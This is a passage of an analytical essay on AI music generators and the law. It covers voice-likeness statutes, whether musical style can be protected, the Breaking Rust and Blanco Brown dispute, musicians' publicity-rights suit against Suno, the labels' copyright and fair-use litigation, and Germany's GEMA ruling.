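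The draft's planned start date of 1 July 2026 passed, and the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, brought forward a bill in October. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reported that she hoped it would take effect at New Year. The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026) noted that it still needed parliament's approval. In early December, Olson (2026) called it a law in the title of *Denmark's unique deepfake law*, but that doesn't prove parliament had passed it.

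| Law | What it covers | Room for parody and comment |
|---|---|---|
| Midler and Waits rulings (California law) | Deliberate imitation of a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product | Informative and cultural uses are generally safe |
| ELVIS Act (Tennessee) | Unauthorised public use of anyone's voice, real or simulated | News, comment, criticism, satire and parody, as far as the First Amendment protects them |
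| NO FAKES (bill) | Realistic computer-generated replicas of anyone, released without permission | News, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody; also biographical works that don't pass as authentic |
| Passing off (UK) | Misleading the public about a product's origin or approval | No special exception, but an obvious parody rarely misleads |
| Danish proposal (as sent to the EU) | Realistic digital imitations of anyone, published without consent | Mainly satire, parody, pastiche or social criticism, unless it is seriously harmful misinformation |

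The Danish exception for pastiche could matter a lot in music. Someone who released an affectionate Stones imitation in a cloned Jagger voice might argue that it was mainly pastiche, and Jagger complained about exactly that sort of song.

### Natural sound-alikes and free speech

Some people naturally sound like someone famous. Critics have told Josh Kiszka of the American band Greta Van Fleet for years that he sounds like Led Zeppelin's Robert Plant, and it would be absurd if Plant could stop him from singing. The NO FAKES bill avoids this problem by covering only computer-generated voices, so it wouldn't have helped Midler against Hedwig's imitation. The ELVIS Act's wording is riskier because "simulation" could describe a man imitating Jagger in a Nashville tribute band, who would then have to rely on the exceptions for protected speech.

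The bill's limit to computer-generated voices doesn't settle every case. In 2024 the actress Scarlett Johansson complained that a ChatGPT voice called Sky sounded like her. OpenAI replied that it had recorded a different actress using her natural speaking voice, but withdrew Sky anyway. If a singer who sounds like Jagger licensed a clone of his own voice, listeners might still identify the result as Jagger. The bill's test is whom people can identify, so the soundalike's consent might not be enough. The bill also requires that the person releasing the replica know it is unauthorised. That should protect some honest users, but probably not after Jagger's lawyers had written to them.

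Cruz objected on free-speech grounds, asking whether the bill might catch the AI-generated videos that President Trump shares, or satire from sites like The Onion. Blackburn replied that the bill was aimed at scams that would plainly be illegal offline. As written, the bill has exceptions for satire and parody, which address much of Cruz's concern. Bennett (2026), general counsel of the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, defended the bill on constitutional grounds in *The NO FAKES Act is urgent, carefully crafted and constitutionally sound*.

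The takedown rules are a more serious problem for speech. A platform that receives a complaint about a parody loses almost nothing by removing it, but risks a lawsuit over whether the parody was "bona fide" if it keeps it up, so many would remove it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, made much the same criticism of an earlier version of the bill. A good exception for parody helps people who go to court, but few will do that over a short parody.

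Others object to treating a voice as property at all. RightsTech's *A NO FAKES Act for Every Face in the Crowd?* suggested that Congress could rely on fraud or identity theft law instead. In Denmark's case, Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026), in *Copyright or personality rights?*, argued that copyright is the wrong basis for protecting people's physical traits. Copyright normally rewards someone for making a work, and people don't make their own physical traits.

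A voice treated as property can also be licensed. This is useful to a singer such as Grimes, who invited people to use her voice for a share of the royalties. It is less attractive to a newcomer whose label wants the right to clone her voice as part of her first record contract. The NO FAKES bill forbids living people from selling that right outright, generally limits licences to ten years, and requires a reasonably specific written description of the intended uses. Jagger could easily refuse a cloning clause, but a newcomer with only one offer might sign anyway.

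## Making songs in the style of a band

A person can ask a music generator for a song "in the style of the Rolling Stones" and get one that copies neither Jagger's voice nor any tune the band has recorded. Jagger said only that a creative person wouldn't make such a song. He criticized exact copies more harshly, and American law is also stricter about them. It gives singers some rights over their voices but doesn't let anyone own a musical style.

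### Songs, recordings and styles

Much of the Stones' style is easy to describe. Since the late 1960s Richards has often tuned his guitar to an open G chord and left off the lowest string. He and the second guitarist interweave their parts, so it can be hard to tell who is playing lead. The drums tend to land slightly behind the guitar, and Jagger sings in a drawl. Anyone may write a new song with all of these features. Copyright in "Start Me Up" covers its particular melody, riff and words, and a separate copyright covers the sounds the band recorded.

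American copyright law protects only the particular way somebody has expressed an idea or method, not the idea or method itself, however original it is. Courts generally treat style as an idea.

Since generators arrived, many artists and writers have asked for more legal protection for their styles. Their requests appear in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1*, a 2024 report mainly about fake voices and likenesses. They argued that the time and skill needed for imitation used to limit the damage, but a generator can produce an almost endless supply. One artist wrote that the top Google result for the American artist Kelly McKernan was an AI imitation of her style. The Office took such harms seriously but didn't recommend a federal right to protect style "at this time".

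It gave two main reasons. A right in style would conflict with the rule about ideas, and in most cases nobody can define a style separately from particular works. The law professor Pamela Samuelson told the Office that a style is far too abstract to protect if people can find it only by looking at several works together. For example, the Stones' "Wild Horses" is a country ballad and "Miss You" is close to disco, so a right in the band's style would have to cover both or leave out some of its best-known songs. Google and the Electronic Frontier Foundation added that later artists must be able to build on earlier styles. Google has an interest in that argument because it sells AI systems, but most musicians also depend on that freedom.

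The Office thought existing law could deal with the worst cases. A request for a song in someone's style might produce a copy of a particular song, which copyright covers. A seller who misleads buyers about who made the music may break unfair competition rules. State laws on the commercial use of a person's identity might also help when people closely associate a style with one performer, though courts disagree. A federal court in Texas treated "performing style" as protectable, while one in New York refused to extend that state's law that far. A Michigan court rejected a claim by the Romantics over the use of their "distinctive sound" in a video game, because the sound was that of one copyrighted song. The Office suggested that this law may be undeveloped because easy, near-perfect imitation is new, and said it might reconsider if existing protections prove inadequate.

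The line between a song and a style can also be unclear. In 2015 a jury decided that Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams's "Blurred Lines" had copied Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up", although the songs are more obviously alike in groove and party atmosphere than in tune. An appeals court upheld most of the verdict in 2018, but one judge dissented, saying the decision let Gaye's family "copyright a musical style". Another appeals court took a narrower view in 2024, ruling for Ed Sheeran in a dispute over Gaye's "Let's Get It On". It held that a common chord sequence played in a common rhythm was too basic for anyone to own.

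The risk for someone imitating the Stones therefore grows as the request gets more specific. "Loose, bluesy rock with two guitars" describes hundreds of bands, but a request would describe "Sympathy for the Devil" if it asked for a samba beat with maracas, piano, a narrator who has been present at famous crimes, and backing singers going "woo-woo".

### Blanco Brown and "Walk My Walk"

"Walk My Walk", the AI-generated song that led Billboard's country download chart in November 2025, shows how little musicians can do when someone borrows their style. Few people still buy downloads, so a song can top that chart with a few thousand sales. But Billboard had already counted at least seven AI or AI-assisted songs on its charts, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Walk My Walk* (2025). The act behind the song, Breaking Rust, has a computer-generated white country singer as its public face. Whiskey Riff,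 a country music site, noted that the act promised "Outlaw Country" on its social media pages and didn't mention AI there.

Blanco Brown, a Black country artist whose song "The Git Up" was a hit in 2019, heard about "Walk My Walk" when many of his friends messaged him. Associated Press' *AI country hit 'Walk My Walk' built on Blanco Brown's sound* stated as fact that the vocal phrasing and melodic shape came from him, but its evidence is too weak to establish that. Streaming services credit the song to Aubierre Rivaldo Taylor, who is also credited as the writer for another AI act, Defbeatsai. An Instagram page for Defbeatsai promoted a music generator app, and the app's listed developer, Abraham Abushmais, co-wrote a couple of songs on Brown's 2019 album. Abushmais didn't reply to the news agency.

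These links suggest that somebody around Breaking Rust may have known Brown's music well. They don't show that anyone asked a generator to imitate him. Brown did mention somebody typing his name into an AI system, but he was repeating what a friend had told him.

Music Business Worldwide's *Two artists say AI act Breaking Rust ripped them off* reported that a second musician, the independent country singer Bryan Elijah Smith, accused Breaking Rust of taking elements of his music, his image and the wording he uses to describe his genre. Smith filed a claim with Spotify, which briefly removed the song, then put it back. Both men could be right, since they complained mostly about different things. But it is also possible that "Walk My Walk" resembles many gravelly, stomping country songs, and that several singers of such songs hear themselves in it. The article pointed out that artists in this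 position may struggle to prove they were the source.

Even with proof, Brown would have no copyright claim over his phrasing or general style. He would need to show that the song copied one of his melodies or recordings, or rely on laws that protect voices.

Brown instead released his own recording of "Walk My Walk", then a second version in which he rewrote the words and rearranged the music. He told the Associated Press that if anybody was going to sound like him, it should be him. A musician normally needs the songwriter's permission to release a song with new lyrics. If a generator wrote all of "Walk My Walk", though, nobody owns the song in the United States, and Brown needed no permission. This is uncertain because Taylor is credited on the song and may have written some of the words.

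Brown was most troubled that the song's AI singer was given a white face. "It's a white AI man with a Black voice," he told the Associated Press, and the article connected this with Nashville's long history of other people getting credit for Black artists' ideas. But he said he wasn't against AI. Real people borrowed from him every day without credit, he said, so "I don't care if it's a robot or a human".

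### How generators handle artists' names

Most people who want a Stones-like song would type the band's name, but generators commonly limit this in some way. Suno has said it doesn't label its training recordings by artist and that it filters the names of artists, songs and albums out of prompts. It used to refuse a prompt containing a band's name and ask the user to change it. By August 2026 it was replacing some names with descriptions of similar styles. In Suno's own example, reported in *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment* (Klein, 2026), "Duran Duran" becomes "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock". Musicians suing the company say the filters are unreliable.

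If the replacement works as Suno describes, it removes most of what is particular to the artist, because those three labels fit hundreds of acts from the 1980s. But someone who asks for a named band now gets a song, where they once got an error message.

Suno says it wants to help people make "original new music" rather than copies of existing music. A new song in the style of the Rolling Stones could meet that standard and still be the kind of song Jagger complained about.

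### The Isbell lawsuit

On 31 August 2026, four musicians sued Suno in federal court in Boston. They were Jason Isbell, an Alabama-born songwriter with six Grammys; David Lowery, who sings in Cracker and Camper Van Beethoven; the blues musician Guy Forsyth; and the saxophonist Eduardo Calle. They want to sue on behalf of other musicians in the same position, which would require a judge's approval. Their 84-page filing has 17 claims, and Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno* emphasised that none of them is for copyright infringement.

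The musicians rely mainly on the right of publicity, which under state law lets people control the commercial use of their names and other identifying features. They argue in the *Class Action Complaint* (2026) that this right belongs to the performer even when a record company owns the recordings. They say Suno trained its models in a way that connected musicians' names with their identifying traits, then sold a product in which the name works as a "retrieval key". A user who enters a musician's name gets a song, a written description and a picture that evoke the musician. On this theory, it doesn't matter whether the song copies any recording or is even a good imitation.

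Their main precedent is a 1992 ruling by a federal appeals court that Vanna White, co-host of *Wheel of Fortune*, could claim Samsung had used her identity in an advertisement. The advertisement, from the late 1980s, showed a robot in a wig, gown and jewellery beside a game board like the one on the show. It didn't name White, and no one could have mistaken the robot for her. Isbell and the others say their case is stronger because Suno's system responds to their actual names.

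They also write in the filing that they "claim no ownership of country music" or any other genre, and that they don't want to stop any person or machine from making blues. Oddly, if two people generated identical songs, Suno would owe Isbell something only for the one made with his name. But the law already treats names this way. A pub may hire a band that plays exactly like the Stones, and it gets into trouble only if it puts Jagger's photograph on the poster as though he were coming.

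Parts of the musicians' argument come closer to claiming rights over a style. The filing's examples include the jazz composer Maria Schneider, and the musicians argue that a composer's "recognizable musical persona" identifies her just as well as a voice would. If a court accepted that, Richards might have a claim over his guitar playing, which the laws on voices mostly don't cover.

#### How good is the evidence?

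The musicians' lawyers entered names into Suno and recorded what came back. Isbell's name produced "Paper Bell", an Americana song with fingerpicked guitar. Forsyth's produced a song called "Guy Forsyth", described as "Blues-rock with a swampy mid-tempo shuffle". The lawyers argue that since "nothing but the name went in", anything in the result that identifies the musician must come from what Suno built.

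That is persuasive for some names and weak for others. A swampy shuffle would suit many Texas blues bands. The musicians said in a later filing that Franz Nicolay's name produced folk-punk led by an accordion. His name doesn't suggest an accordion, so the system probably did associate it with the instrument. The lawyers could test this by also entering made-up names that sound as if they come from the same places. If an invented Texan's name also produced swampy blues, Forsyth's example would show very little. They could then ask listeners who hadn't seen the names to match each song to one of ten similar artists.

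Some examples raise another problem for Suno because the name ends up as the song's title, which is hard to explain if the system replaces the name with genre labels before doing anything else. One part of the system may write the title and lyrics using the name, while another part makes the sound using only the labels. Outsiders can't tell, but Suno's records should show whether this is right if the case gets that far.

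#### Suno's defence

Suno asked the court to dismiss the case on 3 November. Klein reported that its lawyers saw "nothing unlawful" in using a musician's name to describe a sound, and compared a prompt to a studio producer asking for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe". They said the First Amendment protects this kind of shorthand. They also argued that Congress deliberately left style unprotected, so states can't create a right over style by calling it identity. *Your voice is not a genre*, in the newsletter The Tokyo Ticker (2026), lists a further argument, that the user, not Suno, writes the prompt.

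The comparison with a producer is a good defence of users but a weaker one of Suno, because the producer isn't selling a machine that responds to Isbell's name. But guitar teachers sell lessons in playing like Keith Richards, and nobody thinks they need his permission. The case may well depend on whether Suno is more like the guitar teacher, who uses the name to describe the lessons, or like Samsung, which used White's identity to attract attention to something else.

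#### Where the case stands

No court has decided whether Suno did anything wrong. On 24 November the musicians filed a new version of their complaint with 16 more plaintiffs, including The Chicks and the estates of the salsa bandleader Willie Colón and the soul singer Sam Moore (Houghton, 2026, *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*). The additions address one of Suno's objections, that four people couldn't sue under the laws of 14 states and Puerto Rico when they lived in only a few of those places and represented nobody who had died.

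The new complaint also covers v6, a model that Suno released in September 2026 and says it built from scratch using only licensed music. The musicians argue that a record company can license a recording but not the performer's identity. They allege that v6 still responds to names, and that it put Colón's name, accent included, into the lyrics of a salsa song.

Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's request for dismissal the next day in light of the new complaint. As The Tokyo Ticker explained, the request attacked the old complaint, which the musicians had just replaced. Suno can still ask for dismissal again. Houghton presented the denial as the judge keeping the case alive and wrote that prompting with names is fast becoming a major legal liability, which overstates the ruling.

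Other cases could also address this question. Elvis Presley's estate sued Suno in California in early November over his name, image and likeness as well as copyright (Henderson, 2026, *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*). In another suit, a court let musicians pursue copyright claims about Suno's output even though they hadn't identified a generated song that closely matched one of their own. Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno* (2026) explains that they had given 100 examples of outputs imitating existing songs or artists, and had alleged that Suno designed its model to mirror the songs it trained on. That is also only an early ruling on whether the claims can proceed.

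Jagger complained about the people who make Stones-like songs. Isbell and the other plaintiffs say their lawsuit concerns Suno's conduct, "not any act by a user". If they win, Suno might have to pay musicians or block their names more thoroughly, but a fan who asked for a Stones-like song would owe nothing.

### What the Stones took from other musicians

The Next Web thought a plea for originality sounded awkward coming from a band that "built an empire on borrowed American blues". Jagger has never hidden the borrowing. In 2026 he told The New York Times that the band owed a "huge debt" to Black music. The Stones took their name from a Muddy Waters song, and their first British album, from 1964, has just one song credited to Jagger and Richards. Most of the others are covers of songs by Black Americans.

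Covers are the least troubling kind of borrowing, because the record names the songwriter, who gets paid. The Stones didn't always credit the songwriter. In 1929 the Memphis bluesman Robert Wilkins recorded "That's No Way to Get Along". He later became a minister and rewrote it to tell the Bible story of the prodigal son. The Stones' "Prodigal Son", on *Beggars Banquet* (1968), follows his version closely, but early copies of the album named Jagger and Richards as the writers. Later copies credit Wilkins, who lived until 1987.

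"Love in Vain", on *Let It Bleed* (1969), is by Robert Johnson, who recorded it in 1937 and died the following year. Early copies of the album didn't name him. ABKCO, the company that controls the Stones' songs from that period, later argued in court that the song was out of copyright. A federal appeals court ruled against it in 2000, so Johnson's side kept its rights. The Stones changed the song a good deal. Richards said there was no point in copying Johnson's playing, and the band added chords, a country feel and a mandolin part by Ry Cooder.

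Shortly before the single "Anybody Seen My Baby?" came out in 1997, Richards's daughter Angela noticed that its chorus sounded like "Constant Craving", a 1992 hit by k.d. lang. Jagger and Richards said they hadn't copied it knowingly, but they added lang and her co-writer Ben Mink to the credits before anyone sued. Lang said she was flattered.

The best-known dispute was over "Bitter Sweet Symphony" (1997), which the Verve built around a sample from an orchestral version of the Stones' "The Last Time". The Verve had permission to use the recording but not the underlying song, which ABKCO also controlled. To get it, the singer Richard Ashcroft had to give up his songwriting royalties to the Stones' side, and Jagger and Richards got the credit. But David Whitaker wrote the famous string line for the orchestral version, and it isn't in the Stones' record. "The Last Time" also drew heavily on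 a gospel song that the Staple Singers had recorded in the 1950s, as Richards later acknowledged, though he considered the song too old for anyone to own. In 2019 Jagger and Richards gave Ashcroft their rights in "Bitter Sweet Symphony".

Jagger has also defended himself against a claim of copying. The Jamaican singer Patrick Alley said that Jagger's solo single "Just Another Night" (1985) copied a song of the same name that Alley had recorded earlier. He pointed out that the drummer Sly Dunbar had played on both. At the trial in White Plains, New York, Jagger testified and played tapes of himself working out the song. In 1988 the jury decided that he hadn't copied Alley.

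These cases vary too much to support a single verdict on the band. Leaving Wilkins's name off his own song was worse than generating a new song with AI that sounds vaguely like the Stones, but playing in the style of Muddy Waters was not. Even if Jagger had behaved badly in every case, he could still be right about AI.

### Learning from the blues and asking for a Stones song

The most obvious difference is effort. In the winter of 1962–63, Richards and the guitarist Brian Jones spent much of their time in a London flat, working out how the two guitars fitted together on Jimmy Reed's records. Writing a prompt takes a few seconds. But the band's practice did nothing for Wilkins or the other people it borrowed from. The singer who imitated Tom Waits had also spent years on his impression, and Waits still won in court.

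Effort matters more for its effect on the imitator. Isbell's filing describes how the session players of Muscle Shoals, Alabama, taught and shaped him when he was young, and contrasts a child trying out a riff with a machine trained on nearly everything online. In the *Class Action Complaint*, he and the others say that a human learner hears music slowly, imperfectly and "without direct commercial purpose". The last part isn't true of the Stones, who were soon playing for money. The point about imperfection is more useful, because someone who copies Jimmy Reed badly for a year can play the guitar by the end of it, usually with some habits that aren't Reed's. Generating a Stones song doesn't make anyone a better player. This supports Jagger's remark about creative people, but it doesn't show that the person who skipped the work has wronged the Stones.

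Bands and AI generators don't have to differ on credit and payment. The Stones publicly named their heroes, and in 1965 they got Howlin' Wolf onto the American television show *Shindig!*, where a large young audience saw him. They paid royalties on most of their covers, but they didn't pay anyone for the general style of Chicago blues, and no law required them to. Someone who asks a generator for a song in the Stones' style could likewise credit the band on the release, and the generator company could pay the musicians it trained on. Often this doesn't happen, which is a fair complaint about how people and companies behave now.

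It is much harder, however, to trace the sources of a generated song. A listener who liked "Prodigal Son" could eventually find Wilkins's name on the record and buy his music. A person who generates a blues song can't find the particular guitarist behind a phrase, if there was one. The same problem could matter in a case like Alley's. In American law, someone who writes a tune independently hasn't copied it, and Jagger's working tapes helped him show that he had written his song independently. The user of a generator may never have heard the earlier song, but the system may have trained on it, and the user usually can't check. This difference is real, although a company could reduce it by keeping good records and letting people search them.

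Scale is the strongest reason for concern. The Stones have released about 400 songs in more than sixty years. At one song a minute, one person using an AI generator could make as many in under seven hours, and thousands of people could do it on the same day, whereas a tribute band can play only one pub at a time. But a song that nobody hears does little harm to the band it imitates, and people seem to play very few of the AI-generated songs available to them. Jagger is also unusually safe, since fans looking for the Stones will find them. The danger is greater for someone like Smith or McKernan, whose audience may find the imitation first. A person who makes one such song for fun adds very little to that problem.

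Jagger's remark makes most sense if the important difference is whether the borrower adds anything. When the Stones played "Love in Vain", they wanted it to sound unlike Johnson's record. A person who asks for a new song in the style of the Stones wants the opposite, and the generator succeeds if the result contains nothing the Stones wouldn't have done. That difference is real, but it depends on what people are trying to do, not on whether they use AI. A tribute band playing real guitars also tries to add nothing. If the fisherman asked for Stones-like guitars behind his own words about selling his boat, he would add more to his source than the Stones added to "Prodigal Son".

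## Whether musicians must agree to training on their recordings

Jagger's answer, as Stereogum reprinted it, does not mention the recordings used to train music generators, although The Next Web brought them up. Someone could follow his rule while using a system trained on every Stones album without anyone asking the band.

The band's record company does object to training on its recordings without permission. Capitol Records, which released *Foreign Tongues*, is suing Suno for doing so. Its parent company, Universal Music Group, and Sony Music are also plaintiffs.

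### The labels' suits against Suno

On 24 June 2024, labels belonging to Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in federal court in Boston and Udio in New York. In the Boston complaint (UMG Recordings, 2024), the labels asked for up to $150,000 for each recording Suno had copied. They listed 560 recordings as examples because Suno wouldn't say what it had trained on.

In its August 2024 reply, quoted in 404 Media's *AI Music Generator Suno Admits It Was Trained on Essentially All Music*, Suno said its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet. Its lawyers conceded that many of Universal's recordings were probably in the data, but argued that the copying was legal.

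The labels argue that Suno broke the law when it copied their recordings for training, even if no user ever got anything like them. They don't currently claim that the songs people make with Suno are illegal copies. UMG Recordings' *First Amended Complaint* (2026) uses songs that resemble famous records only as evidence of what Suno trained on, probably because the rule that makes tribute albums legal would protect many of them. Jagger complained about music that sounds like his band, so his objection has little overlap with his label's.

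Once the labels had access to Suno's training data, they used an audio-fingerprinting service to search it for their recordings. Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future* reported that in May 2026 the labels asked to add 61,026 recordings to the case and called these a small fraction of the matches. Judge F. Dennis Saylor refused the request in August but suggested a separate suit. The labels filed one on 18 September over 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026).

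The number of recordings matters because American copyright owners can often claim a fixed sum per work instead of proving what they lost. The sum is normally between $750 and $30,000, but can reach $150,000 if the copying was wilful. At the maximum, the original 560 recordings would cost Suno $84 million and the 60,202 would cost about $9 billion, more than the $5.4 billion investors valued the company at in June. At the minimum, the 60,202 would cost about $45 million. Because the range is so wide, both sides have a reason to settle before a jury decides the amount.

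Suno answered the second suit on 20 October. PayAuthors reported that Suno again admitted using a program called YT-DLP to download training audio from YouTube, but denied that this was unlawful. Suno's main defence is fair use, the American rule that permits some copying of protected works without permission. It also accused the labels of misusing their copyrights to extend a monopoly over music.

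On 30 October Suno asked the court to pause the second suit until Saylor decides the fair use question in the first, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). He doesn't appear to have ruled on that request by early December. He set a new deadline of 22 June 2027 for motions that could decide the first case without a trial, so a fair use ruling is unlikely before the second half of 2027.

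Other owners have already sued. Besides the Elvis Presley suit, *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement* (Chen, 2026) reported one in November by owners of rights to Eminem's tracks. The publisher Round Hill sued in August and says its damages could reach $1 billion.

It's uncertain whether any Rolling Stones recordings are at issue in the labels' suits. 404 Media's *Listen to the AI-Generated Ripoff Songs That Got Udio and Suno Sued* named the Beatles, the Beach Boys and about twenty other acts from the labels' 2024 lists, but not the Stones, though these were only examples. Most of the band's 1960s recordings are probably absent from the lists because they belong to ABKCO, which isn't among the named plaintiffs. UMG Recordings' *Exhibit A* (2024), from a separate case against the telephone company Verizon, lists "Love in Vain", "Midnight Rambler" and other Stones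 tracks under ABKCO's name. Universal could have included later Stones albums. Whatever is on the lists, a company that gathered nearly all the decent music files it could find very probably trained on the Stones.

### The fair use factors

Fair use is a defence, so Suno has to prove it. A court weighs four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the copyrighted work
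- how much of the work the user copied
- the effect on the market for the work or on its value

Suno relies on two June 2025 rulings in which California judges found that Anthropic and Meta made fair use of books when they trained AI systems on them. The rulings don't bind the Boston court, and Music Business Worldwide has pointed out that their reasoning may not apply to music.

The labels' argument about the purpose of Suno's copying relies on a 2023 Supreme Court decision about Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince. The Court held that a commercial use is less likely to be fair if it serves much the same purpose as the original. The labels say that people play records for pleasure, and that Suno copied records to sell people other music to play for pleasure. Suno replies that it copied the recordings in a back-end process the public never hears, and that its purpose was to build a new product.

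A 1992 video game case is a helpful precedent for Suno. Accolade had copied Sega's programs to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console, and an appeals court allowed the copying even though the new games competed with Sega's. But Accolade was looking for technical requirements, while Suno wanted its system to learn what makes music sound the way it does, which is much closer to what the labels sell.

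The second factor clearly favors the labels, because copyright protects creative works more strongly than factual ones, and songs are creative. Suno's best reply is that it sought general patterns that nobody owns, such as the rhythm of a blues shuffle. This factor may not matter much, since both California judges counted it against the AI companies and still ruled for them.

The labels point out that Suno copied whole recordings. In 2015, however, a court let Google scan entire books for a search service that showed readers only short snippets. Suno can argue that a system must be trained on whole songs to learn how songs are built, and that users receive patterns rather than the songs themselves. Although the labels aren't suing over what users generate, memorisation matters to the case because each time a Suno model reproduces a famous chorus, it gets harder for the company to argue that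 only patterns reach the public.

### Market harm

One of several kinds of market harm the labels describe under the fourth factor is the loss of ordinary licences. Instead of paying to use B.B. King's "The Thrill Is Gone", an advertising agency could generate a slow minor blues for almost nothing. That may well happen, but the agency could also hire a blues band to play something similar, and the labels would have no claim against the band. The labels will need evidence that actual buyers chose a generated song over a recording they would otherwise have licensed.

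The labels also say that Suno threatens the market for selling AI companies permission to train. That market barely existed for music generators when the labels sued in 2024, but the later deals with Suno and Udio show that such companies will pay. Suno can object that this argument is circular, because the labels are entitled to a fee only if Suno needed permission, which the court has yet to decide. Both California judges rejected the authors' version of the argument for roughly that reason.

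The most consequential argument is about dilution. The labels say Suno can produce music so fast that it may overrun the market for human recordings. Streaming services generally pool a share of subscribers' money and divide it in proportion to plays. Suppose a pool holds $1 million and human musicians get all 100 million plays, or one cent each. If generated songs add 10 million plays and no new subscribers, each play earns about 0.91 cents, and the human musicians lose about $91,000 even though people listen to them as much as before. If the generated songs instead replace 10 million of the human musicians' plays, the musicians lose $100,000.

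The actual loss on streaming services so far seems much smaller. In the second suit, the labels cite Deezer's figures for uploads, but an uploaded track earns nothing from the pool until somebody plays it. If genuine listening to AI-generated tracks is below half a percent of streams, a musician who earns $1,000 a month from streaming would lose less than $5. Harm may be easier to find in background music for shops and online videos, since the people who choose it often don't care who is playing.

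Judges also disagree about whether dilution counts against fair use. In the Anthropic case, William Alsup compared the argument to complaining that teaching children to write well creates more competition for authors. In the Meta case, Vince Chhabria thought a flood of competing works could often defeat a fair use defence, but he ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered hardly any evidence of such a flood. The labels have had two years and plenty of money to gather evidence. The argument may also suit music better than books, because a listener can get through fifty generated songs in an afternoon.

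Even so, the labels would have to show that training on their recordings, rather than AI music in general, caused the harm. Suno now sells a model that it calls its best yet and says it trained without Universal's or Sony's recordings. If that's true, a company with permission to use its training recordings could have produced much of the same volume of AI music, and the labels would have lost the money anyway. But Suno would then find it hard to argue that nobody could build a good generator without taking every available recording.

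### The downloads from YouTube

Suno could win on fair use and still lose part of the case because of how it got the recordings. The labels first raised this objection in September 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Inspired by Anthropic's $1.5B book piracy payout, record labels accuse Suno* (2025). Anthropic's payout followed from Alsup's ruling that training was fair use but collecting pirated books was not.

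YouTube gives every video one address for the page viewers see and another for the video file. It hides the second address with a code that it changes from time to time, known as a rolling cipher. The labels say YT-DLP gets around the cipher and saves a permanent copy. They want up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, which could add about $150 million if Suno downloaded each of 60,202 recordings once.

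The outcome may depend on whether YouTube's cipher controls access to recordings or only prevents copying. American law forbids breaking a digital lock that controls access to a work, but it doesn't forbid the act of breaking one that only prevents copying. Suno argued that the labels were confusing the two, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Song Generator Objects to Labels' Request to Add Piracy Claim* (2025). In Suno's view, the cipher doesn't control access because anyone may watch a music video on YouTube. The labels answer that it controls access to the file, and that fair use is no defence to breaking the lock. In April 2026 the judge in the Udio case let Sony pursue a similar claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026). He decided only that Sony had alleged enough to continue.

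### GEMA's win in Munich

The Munich Regional Court ruled against Suno on 31 July 2026 in a lawsuit brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and publishers in Germany. GEMA had sued over compositions that included Alphaville's "Forever Young", Lou Bega's "Mambo No. 5" and Boney M.'s "Daddy Cool".

According to *Humans 1, AI 0* (Green, 2026), Suno argued that its model had only learned patterns and didn't store songs. The court rejected this because GEMA had shown that prompts could make the model reproduce the songs. The court seems to have treated a model that can reproduce a song as containing a copy of it.

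Suno also relied on the European exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. The court held that the exception covers temporary copies made for analysis but not memorisation, and that the songs Suno could generate went far beyond analysis. It made no difference that Suno had trained its models in the United States, because people could use them in Germany.

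The court ordered Suno to disclose what it had earned from the infringement so that GEMA can claim damages. Suno said it disagreed with the ruling and was considering an appeal. The company retired its older models in September, so the judgment may now matter mainly for damages and for other European cases, such as the Danish society Koda's suit in Copenhagen.

Green called the decision a clear judgment that training without a licence is illegal, which goes further than the reasoning in the article. A developer whose system memorised nothing could still try to rely on the European exception that lets companies mine works they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved the right. Under that exception, a musician who has done nothing has in effect agreed. American fair use gives owners less say, because if Suno's training was fair use, it was fair use even when musicians had told the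 company not to train on their recordings.

### Paying for permission

Warner settled with Suno in November 2025 and licensed music to it for v6, which came out in September 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026) reported that Warner chose which music to provide, and that BMG's recordings were being added. Suno shares part of its revenue with the companies, which decide how to divide their shares. In April, the distributor Believe blocked songs made with Suno, but Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) later reported that music from participating Believe artists was being added to the models.

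Suno hasn't disclosed the terms, but a rough calculation suggests that few musicians will get rich. Suno's yearly subscription revenue had passed $300 million by February. If it split half of that equally among ten million recordings, each would earn $15 a year before any label took its cut. Famous recordings might earn more, though it is hard to measure how much one song contributed to a model.

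Universal and Sony argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). They may mean the information Suno collects from users. The service makes two versions of every song and records which one the user prefers, and Suno says it used these choices to train v6. Its older models, which had learned from the disputed recordings, presumably made many of those songs. This links v6 to the recordings, but only indirectly, since v6 could have learned from the choices which choruses people like without ever processing a Universal recording.

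Suno's users give permission too, probably without noticing, because its terms of service let the company train on anything they submit. If the fisherman uploads a recording of himself playing his tune on the accordion, he has agreed to let Suno train on it. Suno says that v6 used only people's preferences and not their uploads, but the terms allow it to use uploads in the future.

Universal settled with Udio in October 2025 and gave it a licence for a "walled garden" service, where people can generate music but can't download it or release it elsewhere. Bloomberg Law's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025) reported that Warner settled with Udio the following month, in a deal for models trained on "licensed and authorized music". Sony still has two suits against Udio.

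The walled garden largely prevents dilution, because songs that never leave Udio don't compete for Spotify's royalty pool. But the fisherman could write every word and hum every note of his song about the boat, easily meeting Jagger's conditions, and still have no way to release it. Suno prefers to let paying users release their songs, though it has limited how many they can download each month.

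### Whether a label can agree for the artist

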